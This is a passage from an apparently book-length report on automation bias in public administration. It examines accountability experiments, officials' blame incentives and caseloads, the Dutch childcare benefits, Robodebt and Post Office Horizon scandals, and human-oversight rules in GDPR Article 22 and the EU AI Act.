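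## Do higher stakes and accountability make people check?

Officials have to justify their decisions only if someone might ask them to. In a flight simulator, students who had to justify their performance made fewer errors, but the same requirement made no significant difference to airline pilots. In an agency, it could even lead officials to follow advice they think is wrong, if they are blamed more for mistakes made by overriding the advice than for mistakes made by following it.

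### Harm to the claimant and cost to the official

A mistake harms the claimant and the benefits official to different degrees, so higher stakes for the claimant don't necessarily make the official check more. If the government doubled the size of advances, a wrong refusal would do the claimant more harm, but the official's own loss would stay the same. She might still check more because she cares about claimants. The earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile leaves out this motive.

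There is little direct evidence about stakes. In Skitka's imaginary emergencies, greater danger sometimes changed which action students preferred, but it did not make them favour the gauges or the computer overall. The small bonus that Beck and colleagues offered their crowdworkers made no meaningful difference either. Even physical danger may not be enough to make people check. The column in The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. They had a stronger personal reason to pay attention than any benefits official has, though they may have trusted Volvo to keep them safe.

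High stakes also don't help people who have little chance to check. During the Iraq war, American Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the operators had confusing displays, too little training and ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

### When having to explain a decision helps

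Lerner and Tetlock (2003) drew on research about individuals, relationships and institutions to propose a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes matters worse. Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the early 1980s, said in an interview with Beck (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgement. In the form that does, people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

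These conditions make sense if people look for the easiest way to satisfy whoever they answer to. Someone who knows what the audience wants to hear can say it, and someone who has already decided can look for reasons to support the decision. Only someone who hasn't decided and can't predict the objections has to consider the evidence on both sides. The benefits official can usually predict the objections, because she knows what her manager thinks about fraud.

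Even well-designed accountability can make decisions worse. Tetlock and Boettger reported in 1989 that it magnified the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant details weaken people's use of relevant ones. An official who expects to be questioned about a decision may read the whole file and then give too much weight to details that predict nothing.

What officials must answer for also matters. *Outcome accountability* means answering for how a decision turned out, as when an agency counts payments to fraudsters. *Process accountability* means answering for how the official reached the decision, as when an agency checks whether the official compared the score with the documents. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability generally did better, leading people to search for information more thoroughly and estimate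 probabilities with better calibration. One proposed reason is that people held accountable for outcomes are told to be accurate but not how, and feel added stress about results they can't fully control.

Outcome accountability has some advantages too. It improved performance on tasks that required holistic judgement, though it worsened it on simple analytical ones. In another experiment, by Arkes and colleagues in 1986, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had given them. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage people to look for something better than the established method. An algorithm's score is also a rule of this kind, so judging officials by results might lead them to override it more often. This would improve decisions only if their own methods beat the software, and most of the bail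 judges described earlier did worse when they overrode the algorithm.

Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results apply directly to organisations. Most experimenters deliberately left people unsure which procedures the evaluators would approve of, so people had to prepare a broad defence. Agencies write their procedures down. If the benefits agency's manual tells staff to consult the score, an official can satisfy a process audit by recording that she did. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. They usually invited people under process accountability to an interview about their reasoning, but sometimes just paid those under outcome accountability a bonus for good results. Part of the apparent benefit of process accountability could come from the respect people are shown when they are invited to explain their reasoning.

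*Do the Right Thing* supports the worry that accountable people may cater to a known audience. In its experiment, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to favour information that the people they answered to would find acceptable.

### Students, pilots and a feeling of accountability

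In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students in a flight simulation accountable for different aspects of their performance and told them they would have to justify it. According to the summary in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, accountability reduced both omission and commission errors and improved overall performance. Errors fell when students had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An agency that holds staff accountable only for how many files they close should not expect the same benefit.

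Accountability reduced omission errors, whereas the short lesson on automation bias in Skitka's crew experiment had reduced only commission errors. Someone who expects to justify a whole session has a reason to keep watching even when no directive appears. The accountability experiment also met most of Tetlock's conditions, since the students had no earlier decisions to defend and no manager whose opinions they knew.

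A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants with the worse aid made more errors, but not if they were accountable. If the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of aid and accountability had only 13 people, so this is weak evidence that accountability fully protects people from a bad aid.

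The 1998 experiment with airline pilots is harder to fit with these results, because imposed accountability had no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues also compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those with what the researchers called an internalised perception of accountability were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors.

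This second result is only a correlation, because the researchers could decide which pilots to hold accountable but not which pilots would feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots might also have described themselves as accountable because they had just checked everything. The researchers also made the comparison after the fact, when a chance pattern is easier to mistake for a real one. The 1996 study by Burdick and colleagues seemed to contradict the pilot study, but it also reported its benefit for people who *perceived* themselves as accountable, so the two may agree more than they first appear to.

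If the feeling does cause people to check, an agency still has to produce it, and the pilot study suggests that a demand from above may not be enough. Professional pilots already answer to their airline and to regulators, so one more demand from an experimenter may have changed little. The students had no such duties, which left more room for accountability to work. Benefits officials are more like the pilots in this respect. However, the non-significant result for pilots does not rule out a small benefit from imposed accountability.

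Mosier and colleagues report that the pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. An official who writes "documents consistent with score" after a refusal might likewise be sincere but wrong. A log of which documents she opened would be better evidence of how she made the decision than her own account.

### Accountability and stereotypes

Accountability might also reduce selective adherence. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat plan to repeat their experiment on teachers' contracts, but with some participants randomly chosen to be held accountable before the decision. They hypothesize that these participants will be less inclined than the control group to follow a score because it fits a stereotype. The conference abstract reports no result.

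The effect of accountability would be hard to detect. In a March 2020 experiment, Dutch citizens followed the low score 3.7 percentage points more often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname. Even if accountability removed that gap completely, researchers would need roughly 8,000 participants, about nine times as many as in that experiment, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Social desirability would again be a problem, since accountable participants have even more reason to avoid looking prejudiced. In an agency, though, officials' wish to avoid looking prejudiced might protect claimants, as long as officials expected someone to examine each decision.

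### When blame favours the software

An official who answers for her decisions can minimise blame without maximising accuracy. Let *p* be the chance that the software's advice is wrong. Let *Bo* be the blame she would receive for a mistaken override, and *Bf* the blame for following bad advice. If she follows the advice, her expected blame is *p* × *Bf*. If she overrides it, her expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *Bo*. Overriding therefore brings less blame only when

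p > Bo / (Bo + Bf)

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that *Bo* is 9 and *Bf* is 1. She should override the advice only if it is more than 90% likely to be wrong. If the letter from the hostel convinces her that a recommendation to refuse is 85% likely to be wrong, her expected blame is 0.85 if she follows it and 1.35 if she overrides it, so she protects herself by refusing a claimant she believes is honest.

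This can happen even if her manager doesn't dislike overrides. Suppose he blames her equally for paying a fraudster and for refusing an honest claimant, but finds out about 45% of the first kind of mistake and only 5% of the second, because most honest claimants give up without appealing. Her expected blame is again nine times higher for paying a fraudster than for refusing an honest claimant.

These incentives also remove the reason to check. Before she opens the letter, the official may think the recommendation has a 6% chance of being wrong. Reading the letter would raise that to 85%, still below the 90% threshold, so she would refuse either way, even if reading it took no time. If the computer records which documents she opens, reading it could leave her worse off, because she could no longer say she hadn't known.

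The agency might prefer a very different threshold. If paying a fraudster and refusing an honest claimant did equal harm, officials should override a recommendation to refuse whenever it was more likely wrong than right. If refusing the honest claimant did twice as much harm, they should override it whenever the chance that it was wrong exceeded one in three.

An official may have a high threshold for overriding the software because she fears one kind of mistake, whatever the software recommends, rather than because she is deferring to it. The next table shows how likely it must be that the advice is wrong before overriding it minimises blame.

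| What brings nine times as much blame | Advice to refuse | Advice to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a fraudster, compared with refusing an honest claimant | 90% | 10% |
| A mistaken override, compared with following bad advice | 90% | 90% |

In the first case, the official follows most recommendations to refuse but readily overrides recommendations to pay, while in the second she follows nearly all of both. To tell the two cases apart, an agency has to see how its staff respond to both kinds of recommendation. The DWP sends staff only the requests that its model rates as high-risk, so reviewers there would behave the same way in either case. If they feared fraud, telling them that the model makes mistakes would probably do little to change their decisions.

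The formula describes someone who cares only about blame and can estimate it, and few officials fit that description. People may also defer to a machine because they expect others to respect its advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that managers who report to outsiders may expect those outsiders to value an algorithm's advice, and that anticipating others' preferences can make decisions worse.

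### How the public assigns blame

Legal scholars have worried about the situation in the second row of the table, because a judge who overrides an algorithm can't point to its advice if something goes wrong. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether the American public assigns blame this way.

In their first study, 2,765 people read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison the driver. Respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

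Following the algorithm's advice did not protect the judge from blame. Respondents blamed a judge who followed it about 0.8 of a point more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected it about 0.5 of a point more. The difference between the two was not significant, and neither was the difference between advice from the algorithm and advice from the probation officer. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge.

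The increases were small, and a second study of 1,423 people in March 2022 found no significant difference between a judge who decided alone and one who followed or rejected the algorithm. That study used only the 40% of respondents who passed an attention check, so its sample is less representative than it sounds. The researchers also had to word the version without advice differently from the others, which could have affected the ratings. But neither study supports the idea that following an algorithm greatly reduces public blame.

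When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. A benefits official's supervisors may be more like those with the most trust, particularly if they chose the software. Some respondents also seemed to blame the judge for *following* advice, because they thought a judge should rely more on personal judgement. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing with the algorithm, but they caution that other influences on people's answers could distort such estimates.

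In both studies, the judge's mistake was to release someone dangerous. The researchers did not ask how much people would blame a judge who imprisoned someone harmless. The results count against a special penalty for overriding advice, but they can't show whether the public blames judges more for one of these mistakes than the other. If people would blame a judge little for imprisoning someone harmless, the judge still has a reason to follow harsh advice and reject lenient advice.

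In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged someone who had acted selfishly or generously after receiving advice from a human or an AI. When the person followed selfish advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (average scores of 37.8 and 35.7), a gap of less than a tenth of the typical spread in answers. When the person defied the advice, the type of adviser made no difference. An official who follows software would therefore have, if anything, a slightly worse excuse than one who follows a colleague.

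### Do judges expect protection?

Judges in Kentucky behaved as if a recommendation made leniency safer for them. Before June 2011, they could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk. The state then added a recommendation not to set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how it calculated risk. Albright reasoned that if recommendations affected judges only by informing them, nothing should change, because the information was not new. If recommendations reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, leniency should increase, and it did.

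The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and she adjusted for the other cases to get the 30–40% increase for marginal defendants. She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could have learned little about them from a risk rating, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group.

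This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but it does not measure blame. Judges may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state's leaders wanted, or treated it as a default that was easier to follow than to reject. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's page for Albright's paper refers more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame. Stevenson and Doleac found that Kentucky's reforms had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed recommendations. If recommendations do protect judges from blame, some judges evidently value that protection much more than others.

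The Kentucky results can also be consistent with the survey results. A judge cares about the blame she expects, and she may overestimate how forgiving the public will be. She may also worry more about prosecutors, colleagues and reporters than about the average voter. Researchers could ask judges to predict the ratings in Ozer and colleagues' study and compare their predictions with the public's answers.

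### Moral buffers and moral crumple zones

Software may also make officials feel less responsible for their decisions, whatever other people think. Mary Cummings used the term *moral buffer* for the psychological distance that an interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, she gives the example of APACHE, hospital software that helps predict when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it only for consultation. Cummings feared that overworked staff would follow its recommendations by default and feel that the computer had made the decision to end life support.

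Cummings's evidence for the buffer is mostly indirect. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70% refused when they could see the other person, but only 35% refused when they could not. The experiments show that distance from a victim can affect whether people obey, but they did not test advice from a computer. A benefits official who never meets claimants is equally distant from them with or without a fraud score.

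Cummings also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Blaming a computer for its errors is different from feeling less responsible for one's own decision, and these students were not making decisions that could hurt anyone. Skitka's flight experiment is more relevant because it linked off-loading responsibility to errors, but that link is only a correlation. A better test would be to give officials the same files with and without a score, then measure how responsible they felt and how much they checked.

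Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, so that they don't spread responsibility among themselves as well as to the computer. Skitka's crew experiment gives little support for this, since students in pairs did not miss significantly more than students flying alone. An agency that stopped requiring a second official's signature might save time without making the first official feel any more responsible.

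Elish's "moral crumple zone" concerns the blame that others assign afterwards. Elish compares the person in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. When the whole system fails, that person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times. The two ideas are compatible, because the official could find it easier to refuse a claimant when she has a score and still take all the blame when the refusal proves wrong.

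The survey experiments support part of Elish's idea, because respondents blamed the judge no less when an algorithm had given the same bad advice. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of academic advising, where responsibility seemed to stay with the human adviser when an AI intervened. But the researchers inferred this from trust ratings, and the AI was always right when it intervened, so the simulation didn't test who would be held responsible for an AI's mistakes.

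Neither experiment tested the central claim about moral crumple zones, that people are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The judge in the drunk-driving case had full authority to choose prison, so blaming the judge may have been fair. To test the claim, researchers could tell some respondents that an official had an hour to study the file and others that she had two minutes. If both groups blamed her equally, that would support the claim.

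## How do workload, rules and office norms change reliance?

An agency decides whether an official gets two minutes or an hour to study a file. In most experiments on automated aids, the researcher sets the time in advance, and time spent on one case doesn't reduce the time for the next. A student in the flight simulator had ten seconds to respond to each gauge, however long the previous response took. But if the benefits official spends half an hour on one claimant, the others wait longer and her manager sees the queue grow.

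Experiments that test one participant at a time also keep the aid fixed. A student who noticed wrong directives could ignore them, but could not discuss them with other participants or ask for a better aid. Officials can complain about software to colleagues and managers, who may fix it or tell them to get on with the work.

### Rationing attention

The political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* popularized the term, argued that street-level officials rarely have enough time for everyone they serve, so they develop routines that ration their attention. He held that "the devices they invent to cope with uncertainties and work pressures" effectively become public policy (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002). On this view, if an official reads only the files with high scores, that routine is the agency's policy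 as far as claimants can tell, even if its manual sets out a different one.

Time per case affects checking more sharply than one might expect. Suppose the official works 450 minutes a day. A request takes her 5 minutes if she follows the score without studying the file, and 15 minutes if she reads everything. (These figures are invented.)

| Requests per day | Files she can read in full | Share read in full |
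|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 40 | 25 | 63% |
| 60 | 15 | 25% |
| 80 | 5 | 6% |

Raising her caseload from 40 to 80 requests cuts the number she reads in full by four-fifths. She has to process every request, so the extra ones take up time she had for checking.

The experiments give only mixed support for the idea that hurried people make more errors. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among the pathology experts, and interruptions did not increase it among the medical students. But those participants still looked at the material, whereas an overloaded official may never open the file. A heavy caseload probably makes officials defer more to the software on average, but the effect also depends on how an official chooses which files to read. If she has time to read only a few in full and picks those with high scores, she will catch more wrong refusals but fewer of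 the frauds that the software missed.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers moved discretion away from caseworkers. In what they call a *screen-level bureaucracy*, staff handle cases through a computer that largely determines how they assess each one. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software handles routine cases without human involvement.

The Dutch student grants office went through both stages. Its officials once had so much freedom that they estimated the income of shopkeepers with poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were doing, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The office began installing computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they "merely pressed a button to indicate their acceptance of the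 computer's decisions". After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

The office had standardised the rules and the information so thoroughly that someone working by hand from the same form would probably have reached the same answer as the officials with the button. The officials' behaviour therefore may not show automation bias, even though it looks like an extreme case of it.

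Less discretion can be an improvement. The head of the old grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Software would have had no data about the car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in similar agencies, which found that decisions complied with the law much more often when expert systems fully supported them. But less discretion hurts people whose circumstances the rules did not anticipate. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but they could no longer do so after the Netherlands automated its fines in the 1990s.

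Software designers now have much of the discretion that caseworkers lost. They decide what vague legal terms mean and which facts count. If a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects every case instead of only one official's cases. The designers of the student grants system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

Designers also set the workload. Suppose the DWP's model referred one in twenty of 1.4 million requests for advances to staff. At 15 minutes a file, the reviews would take 17,500 hours, about what 11 people work in a year. If a designer lowered the threshold so that the model referred one in ten, and the department hired no more staff, they would have only seven and a half minutes for each file. The same reviewers would then appear more deferential because they had less time.

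Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of cases. Software can easily apply a rule that sets the fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the speed limit, but no such rule establishes whether a claimant is lying. This is one reason agencies still have a person review fraud scores.

### Targets, written reasons and signatures

Productivity targets should make officials defer more to software whenever following it is quicker than checking it. Some of the best observational evidence comes from Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Royal Commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes decision-makers who measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A former compliance officer, who testified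 under the pseudonym Craig Simpson, described a "total obsession" with performance indicators.

Managers also had targets. Karen Harfield, the department's general manager for customer compliance, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). Her testimony is good evidence of pressure, but the inquiry did not compare offices with and without targets. A target for reducing successful appeals might have made the same staff check more.

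Requiring officials to give written reasons only when they override an algorithm probably makes them defer to it more, since crowdworkers in a study by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer figures when rejecting one took extra work. An agency could require reasons for every decision, but at two minutes each, this would take the official with 40 requests 80 minutes a day, leaving her time to read 17 files in full instead of 25.

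Requiring a manager's approval can strengthen or weaken deference, depending on which decisions need it. In the old Dutch grants office, line managers signed off officials' decisions, which gave the managers some control over favouritism. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's signature to close a case that the software had marked for mandatory investigation, which made the software's recommendation harder to override. The rule seems to have had little effect there, since workers investigated such cases about as often when the software fault hid the mark. It may have more effect in an agency where officials also expect to be blamed for overriding the software.

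### Feedback, professional identity and skill

People defer more to an automated system when they get no feedback that would give them reason to doubt it. In Robodebt, when people did not answer a letter, it looked to the department as if they had nothing to say. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues from the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports that many were former claimants whose addresses were out of date and who never received the letter. The Royal Commission also found that briefings to the minister in 2016 left out staff concerns and system problems. Feedback can reduce deference, sometimes too much. Dietvorst's participants abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was the better forecaster.

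Officials with a strong professional identity seem to defer less. Busch and Henriksen's *Digital discretion* (2018), a literature review, concluded that the effect of technology on street-level work depends partly on how professionalised the staff are. It also suggested that technology can weaken professional values. The national security professionals in Logg's experiment gave little weight to any advice, and the Allegheny workers did not see it as their job to predict the outcomes the tool predicted. Such independence is useful only if the professional's judgement is good, and the case of the official who thought girls needed smaller grants shows that it can be poor.

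Loss of skill probably strengthens deference over time. The Allegheny workers who noticed underrated families had done the job before the score existed. The Dutch grants office replaced its assessors with people who typed in forms, so by the 1990s few of its staff would have known how to assess a student without the computer. In Australia, the online part of Robodebt worked so badly that the department hired large numbers of short-term and agency staff to handle enquiries, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). These recruits had probably not done the old manual investigations, so they had less to compare the software's answers with. None of this measures how quickly caseworkers lose their skills. The finding that chess students learned less with unlimited AI help is more direct evidence, but those students were acquiring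 a skill rather than losing one.

### When is a failure automation bias?

Saying after a scandal that officials trusted the computer too much can mix up three different problems. An official shows automation bias if she could have checked the output and rejected it, but didn't. If she or someone else objected and the agency insisted that the system was right, the problem was the agency's refusal to doubt it. If nobody examined the case before the decision took effect, the agency had removed the human check. Automation bias is the only one of the three that resembles what happened in the flight simulator, and the only one that better training for the official is likely to reduce. A failure can involve more than one of these problems, so it helps to ask who saw the output, what contrary evidence they had and what they were allowed to do.

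### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm, among other tools, when it wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe the algorithm as a decision aid that used nationality to predict risk. Tax officials reviewed the applications it scored as high-risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

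The contrary evidence was in the documents that parents sent in, such as contracts and proof of payment. Officials could read these, so some may have shown automation bias or selective adherence by treating a high score as a reason to disbelieve a foreign parent's papers. To establish this, researchers would need to compare how officials treated similar papers with and without a high score.

However, the rules could ruin a family even if the official ignored the score. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authority had taken an all-or-nothing approach, under which parents who could not account for a small part of their costs might have to repay the whole benefit. The authority also pursued many families because it suspected their childminding agency, which did not require a score for each parent. An official who thought a parent was honest but had lost one receipt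 had little discretion to act on that belief. The scandal is therefore stronger evidence of harsh rules and institutional suspicion than of individual automation bias.

### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. It did not depend on a machine learning model. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission as calling the system "extremely rigid", because it followed its coded rules until someone changed them.

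The software compared the income people reported each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, it spread the yearly figure evenly across the period of employment and calculated a debt. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. If her employer's record covered the whole year, the software would assign her an income of A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It would then treat part of her benefit as an overpayment.

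Compliance officers used to prevent such mistakes. Meers and colleagues explain that an officer first asked for payslips and then usually wrote to the employer. The officer could use an average only after trying every other way to find the real figures. The department carried out about 20,000 of these investigations a year, whereas the online system sent about 20,000 letters a week. The department expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, about 39 times the old number. It could handle this many because recipients now had to find the pay records themselves, sometimes for work they had done up to six financial years earlier.

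In most cases, the first person who could notice a mistake was the recipient, who had to produce old payslips to correct it. Some staff remained involved, and the scheme included a manual programme as well as the online ones. But a whistleblower said the department did not allow officers to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, but it also introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

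The department had contrary evidence before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but they were too common to be exceptions. A later pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

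Many staff don't seem to have trusted the system. Johnson (2023) reports anonymous submissions in which frontline workers said they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) notes that some public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns. People who write to an inquiry may be unusually critical, and hindsight may have made them more certain of what they knew. But a course on automation bias would have done little for workers who already doubted the software and had no power to stop it.

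Robodebt therefore mostly involved removing human checks, and senior officials then protected the scheme by concealing its flaws. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled a different department while preparing the proposal, and that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people the Royal Commission had referred.

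The Ombudsman's investigation shows how an outside check can fail without anyone deferring to a machine. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme, run by the Department of Human Services (DHS), was operating consistently with the law. Meers and colleagues wrote that the scheme's debts were accurate decisions "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, a debt counts as accurate however little information the department collects. The government eventually reimbursed about 381,000 people a total of A$746 million.

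The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and give them better ways to report problems. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. These remedies suit a failure in which managers ignored staff's doubts, but they would help less in an office where staff had no doubts because they never checked the automated decisions.

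### Horizon

Horizon was accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, that Britain's Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesspeople, recorded sales and counted cash, and Horizon calculated how much cash there should have been. It made no predictions or recommendations. When the cash fell short, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the software had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts.

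Subpostmasters saw Horizon's output first, and many rightly rejected it, because they had their own records and knew whether they had taken any money. But they could not override it or register a dispute on the system. They had to telephone a helpline, and many ended up paying the supposed shortfall from their savings.

Post Office investigators had more power. If they could have asked for data that might reveal a fault, but treated the shortfall as proof of theft, they made something like a commission error. The Post Office gave them little encouragement to ask. A public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams concluded in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and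 the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The main problem in the Horizon case was therefore that an institution refused to doubt its system.

That refusal may have been easier to sustain because the software usually worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year and the software gets 99.99% of the balances right. It would still produce 12 false shortfalls a year. If another 12 subpostmasters a year had shortfalls because they stole money, half of those with shortfalls would be innocent. An investigator who heard one subpostmaster blame the computer might reasonably suspect an excuse, but someone who read all the complaints together would be much more likely to find the fault.

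## Can a required human reviewer catch the algorithm's mistakes?

Lawmakers have mostly tried to prevent wrong automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in the decision. This protects people only if the reviewer catches a good share of the software's mistakes without rejecting too much of its good advice. Reviewers in real agencies catch some mistakes, particularly when they have evidence that the software lacked. But few agencies have measured how many, and most of the laws don't require them to.

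### When has a person made the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, for consent and for decisions that a law authorises with adequate safeguards. If the benefits official's signature means that she counts as the person who refused the advance, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if she never opened the file.

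In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to use a person's sign-off to claim that a decision wasn't automated. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her credit score, which was calculated by the German company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, infer that a decision can count as automated even when the responsible person has full power to decide otherwise.

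On that reading, an official's overreliance could put her agency in breach of Article 22. A court would still have to determine how much she relied on the score, and it can't tell that from how often she agreed with it. An agency that feared a lawsuit might encourage staff to override more often, whether or not the overrides were right.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which would include a fraud score. But the Act also lets organisations automate more decisions than before, as long as they tell people about the decision, listen to their objections and let them ask for a person to intervene. If an official signed a claimant's refusal without reading it, the claimant could therefore gain the right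 to demand a human review afterwards, but not necessarily the right to a human decision in the first place.

In *Automation Bias in Public Administration* (2024), Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich criticise the distinction these laws draw between automated and human decisions, which rests on the assumption that a human decision comes with some quality control. Automation bias can remove that control even when a human signs the decision. They also stress that the bias has technical, psychological, social and organisational causes, so a rule about who signs addresses very little of it.

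This is a strong objection to treating a person's presence as a safeguard. But not all decisions made with algorithmic advice are really automated, since the social workers in Colorado and Allegheny County clearly used their own judgement. Reliance varies by degree, and the same official may study one file and accept the algorithm's advice on the next without checking it. Any legal boundary between "automated" and "human" decisions will therefore misclassify some of hers. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by giving claimants the same rights to an explanation and a challenge whenever a score contributed to a refusal, regardless of who signed it.

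### Duties to oversee AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency towards automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. An earlier European Parliament opinion cited experiments as evidence of the danger, but the final Act does not explain why it names this bias and no other.

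Article 14 does not apply yet. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Systems already in use by these dates generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act as first passed gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

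Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act puts the duty concerning automation bias on the wrong organisation, or at least on too few. Only the developer has an explicit duty, but the agency controls workload, training and accountability. A software company can put a warning on the benefits official's screen, but it can't cut her caseload from 80 requests a day to 40. Article 26 does require agencies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the requirement should include protection against it.

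Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that developers will only tell users that the bias exists. A similar warning did little to protect the students in the flight simulator. Because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that developers must take measures that reduce the bias.

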